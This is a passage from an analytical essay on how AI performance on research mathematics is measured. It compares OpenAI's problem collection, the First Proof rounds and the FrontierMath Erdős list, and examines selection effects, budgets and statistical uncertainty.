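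A result without a Lean proof isn't necessarily wrong, so 3.9% is probably too low. However, *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a warning in the release notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Even if each withdrawal removed a whole group, the rate would fall only from 9.3% to 9.2%, though mathematicians had had only four days to find mistakes in 722 papers.

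Groups also don't correspond exactly to problems. One group covers two conjectures, Courtade–Kumar and Hellinger, and a proof about which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other new papers in the release. So the 9.3% is a rough figure even on OpenAI's own terms.

The bigger difficulty is that OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* doesn't explain how the company chose the 4,000 problems. Questions close to known results would be far easier than famous conjectures. Leech and colleagues note that 9% is well below a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. If OpenAI had moved from a short list of promising questions to a much longer and harder one, the rate would have dropped with no change in the model. The drop would be alarming only if the two rates covered similar problems. Without knowing what the 45% was a percentage of, readers can't tell whether the model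 got better or worse.

OpenAI put the computing behind the average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but this average leaves out failed attempts. If each failed attempt took equally long, the company used about 32 hours of computing for every result it published. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. But one of the most celebrated results, a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis (which Alpöge and Claude proved the following month), did not come from the standard procedure.

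Outsiders can check OpenAI's successes, at least those with Lean proofs. They can't rerun the failures, because the model is private, so they have to take the company's word for the 4,000. A company could raise its reported success rate by leaving out some failed attempts. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, and the failure rate it reported was still high, at about 90%. An advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, but OpenAI declined.

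### Problems whose answers were secret

The companies never chose the problems in First Proof, but at first they still controlled the rest of the test.

| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the systems | Participants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Human help | Nobody checked | None during the run | None during the run |
| Who judged the answers | Informal public discussion | 2 or 3 expert referees per answer, blind | About 30 expert referees in all, blind |
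| Longest human proof allowed | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Best result | At least 5 of 10, by OpenAI's estimate | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

In February the organisers published ten problems and gave everyone a week. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten, according to its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Its chief scientist first claimed six solutions and then at least five, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* described a "chaotic sprint" in which people's prompting broke the rules. OpenAI didn't choose the problems, but it decided how much help the model got and first judged the answers itself, so the result is hard to interpret as a measure of what the model could do alone.

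*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the June round, which was open only to publicly available models. The organisers ran four systems on their own cloud account. Each system received ten problems in a single file and had 24 hours to answer them without further input. Referees saw the answers under code names and passed those that were essentially flawless or needed only minor corrections. Together, the four systems produced passing answers to seven of the ten problems. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credited the best system with six or seven, because some answers were borderline.

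The organisers also filtered the problems before the June test to remove any that a standard method or a closely related published proof would solve. Contributors tried their candidate problems on several models, including versions of ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. These trials eliminated two problems. In one case, a model immediately reduced the problem to a known result, and in the other, a model found a reference that led quickly to the answer. The trial models solved none of the remaining ten.

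This is a mild version of the filter that produced Humanity's Last Exam, and it must have lowered the score a little. If the four systems had solved both discarded problems, their total would have been nine of 12, or 75%, instead of 70%. The trials also left out ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which OpenAI entered in the real test, because it wasn't available on terms that prevented the provider from keeping the problems. The filter therefore removed problems that somewhat weaker set-ups could solve, but left many that the stronger systems could solve.

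In October the organisers added negative marks for wrong answers, to discourage guessing. First Proof (2026) reported that the best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems. ProofCouncil is a harness that calls several companies' models and checks their work. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. Each solved two more than its counterpart had in June, and every problem was solved by at least one system.

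Ten problems are too few to measure that improvement precisely. Even if the problems were a random sample, the Wilson interval would run from about 40% to 89% for seven out of ten and from 60% to 98% for nine. The October problems were also different, with longer human proofs allowed. It is more certain that public systems can now solve many research problems of this kind without human help.

"Of this kind" is an important restriction because every First Proof problem had a human proof of limited length. The contributors therefore knew each problem was solvable, which nobody knows about an open conjecture. Some of the problems were also close to published work. In June, three systems solved a discrete geometry problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a similar question, while none made real progress on a metric geometry problem.

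### Why a list of open problems gets harder

Bloom wanted much harder problems for FrontierMath Erdős. He runs a website that catalogues 1,217 Erdős problems, and he had previously criticised people for treating the collection as a benchmark, because some of the problems are famous and others are obscure questions that nobody had tried very hard to answer. For FrontierMath Erdős, he picked the open problems that seemed most difficult and interesting. Any solution had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a human produced it.

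He and Adamczewski describe the choice as very personal. Seven of the problems are about Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), a favourite topic of both Bloom and Erdős, and a single new idea might solve all seven. The list therefore contains somewhat fewer than 68 independent tests, and results on it give little evidence about the many areas of mathematics that Erdős didn't work on.

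If the test problems must be open, no model can have memorised the answers, but the test also excludes every problem AI has already solved. Suppose an AI can solve 20 of 100 open problems, and its maker uses it to solve 15 of those 20 and publishes the proofs. The AI can solve only five of the 85 problems still open, so a tester who draws from them will measure a success rate of about 6% instead of 20%, even though the AI is as good as before.

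This had already begun to happen by August. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom roughly estimated that AI had already solved three to five Erdős problems of the same calibre. Putting those back on the list and counting them as successes would raise Astra's score from 3% to between 7% and 10%. This calculation is generous to Astra, which might not have solved them all for $300 each, but it shows that leaving out solved problems can matter when the success rate is so low.

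The problem will get worse as AI improves. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Tao warned that good open problems are being "mined in a non-renewable fashion". A new list of open problems in 2027 will leave out everything that AI solved in 2026, so a better model could easily score lower on it. To measure progress, testers would have to keep running models on the original list, but published solutions could then be in the training data. To avoid this, Epoch AI plans to drop problems solved before a model's training ended, which again leaves a smaller and harder list.

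The format also put the models at a disadvantage, because they had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, whereas First Proof accepted ordinary written proofs. When an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May, the written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that Lean's library lacked. A model could find the right argument for one of Bloom's problems and run out of money before formalising it.

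A low score on a list like this isn't necessarily a poor result. An earlier AI agent attempted all 353 Erdős statements then available in a public Lean collection and resolved nine, or 2.5%. Astra's 3% is considerably more impressive, despite the similar rate, because nobody had selected those 353 statements for difficulty and they included variants and parts of problems.

### The same 68 problems with other models and budgets

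Bloom's list is useful for separating the effect of the choice of problems from everything else, because several models have now attempted the same problems with different budgets.

| Who tried the 68 problems | Solved |
|---|---|
| Two older OpenAI models and two of Anthropic's Claude Fable models, $300 per problem | 0 each |
| GPT-6 Astra, $300 per problem | 2 (3%) |
| GPT-6 Astra, repeated attempts, over $220,000 in all | 5 (7%) |
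| Anyone, by any method, up to 29 October | 17 (25%) |

The list was the same each time, so none of the increase from zero to 17 can come from who chose it.

Budget explains part of it. Astra disproved the first problem on Bloom's site, a conjecture from 1931, at a cost of $405. The researchers had accidentally given it nearly twice the intended budget because OpenAI hadn't yet published the model's prices, and they later ruled the solution over the limit. With a $500 limit, Astra would have scored 4%.

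Repeated attempts helped too, but only on some problems. Astra solved one of Bloom's problems in all six attempts and another in all four. It solved two others in one attempt out of three. It made 172 attempts at 56 more problems and solved none of them. A benchmark that allows one attempt will therefore miss a few problems that a model can sometimes solve, but most of Astra's failures look like real limits of that model with those tools.

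A different model then overcame some of those limits. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) credits OpenAI's October release with solving many of the 17. Not all of the solutions fully answer the question Erdős fans care about. For example, three of the 68 conjectures concern how many colours are needed to colour a plane so that points exactly one unit apart always differ. The answer had to be five, six or seven, and Bloom's list has a separate conjecture for each. OpenAI's release includes a proof that five colours aren't enough, which settles one conjecture and leaves the other two open.

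The 25% is also higher than the 9% on OpenAI's own list, which suggests that the company didn't fill its list with easy problems. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the 17 include other people's solutions and OpenAI may have tried especially hard on well-known Erdős problems.

In First Proof's October results, the model had an equally large effect. A system built on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, made major errors in every answer on the same ten problems. It cost about $2,000 to run, slightly more than ProofCouncil, so spending more did not make up for a weaker model. Extra spending did help among the strong systems, where ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra alone, but at about 50 times the cost.

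### The same model on two lists

GPT-6 Astra appeared in both tests, although Epoch AI used a version from just before its release. It solved 70% of First Proof's problems at an average of $3.60 per problem, and 3% of Bloom's with a budget of up to $300 per problem. Nearly all of the gap must come from the difficulty of the problems and the requirement to write Lean, since the model did far worse where the budget was larger.

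One list contained problems that a mathematician had recently solved in a few pages, and the other contained questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. That difference explains the gap better than one chooser being friendlier to AI, since mathematicians outside the AI companies chose both lists and an outside organisation ran both tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had given First Proof unrestricted donations, but neither company chose the problems or graded the answers.

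This is why a single percentage for "research mathematics" is hard to interpret. If nine in ten problems on a list resembled Bloom's and one in ten resembled First Proof's, Astra would solve about 10% of them. With equal numbers of each, it would solve about 36%. OpenAI's 9% comes from a stronger model and a list of unknown difficulty, so it doesn't contradict either test. That result could be remarkable or fairly ordinary, depending on what the other 3,600 or so problems were.

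### Counting solutions from every source

The December count avoids the problem of an unknown list, because AI companies can't easily change which open problems mathematicians have spent decades writing about. It is also the only one of the four with a historical comparison. According to djbinder, 32 of the 100 problems were solved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. This is strong evidence that something changed in mathematics.

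The count includes solutions from every company and from people working with heavy AI assistance, regardless of how many attempts they made or how much they spent, so it isn't the success rate of any one AI. OpenAI alone spent millions of dollars on computing for one famous problem about the flow of fluids, according to TechSpot. Suppose five companies each try all 100 problems, and each has a 7% chance of solving any one of them. If their chances are independent, together they would solve about 30. A total of 32 is therefore compatible with a much lower success rate for each company.

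People put the most effort into the most-discussed problems, because solving them brings the most attention. Obscure problems might be easier, but fewer people will pay to have an AI try them. A ranking by mentions should count only those made before the solutions appeared, since a newly solved problem attracts a burst of papers that could lift it into the top 100.

ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having language models compare them in pairs and judge which is more important. Leech and colleagues found apparent proofs of 90 of these 500 (18%) in OpenAI's release. That is twice the rate on OpenAI's own list, but the two rates can't be compared directly because OpenAI may not have tried all 500. The ranking also depends partly on the judgments of OpenAI's own models.

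The different selections do agree on what share of AI's results were counterexamples, which can take a lot of searching but little theory to find. Some people suspected that AI was mainly good at finding them. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's release the share was 21%. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the solutions in djbinder's count probably came from that release.
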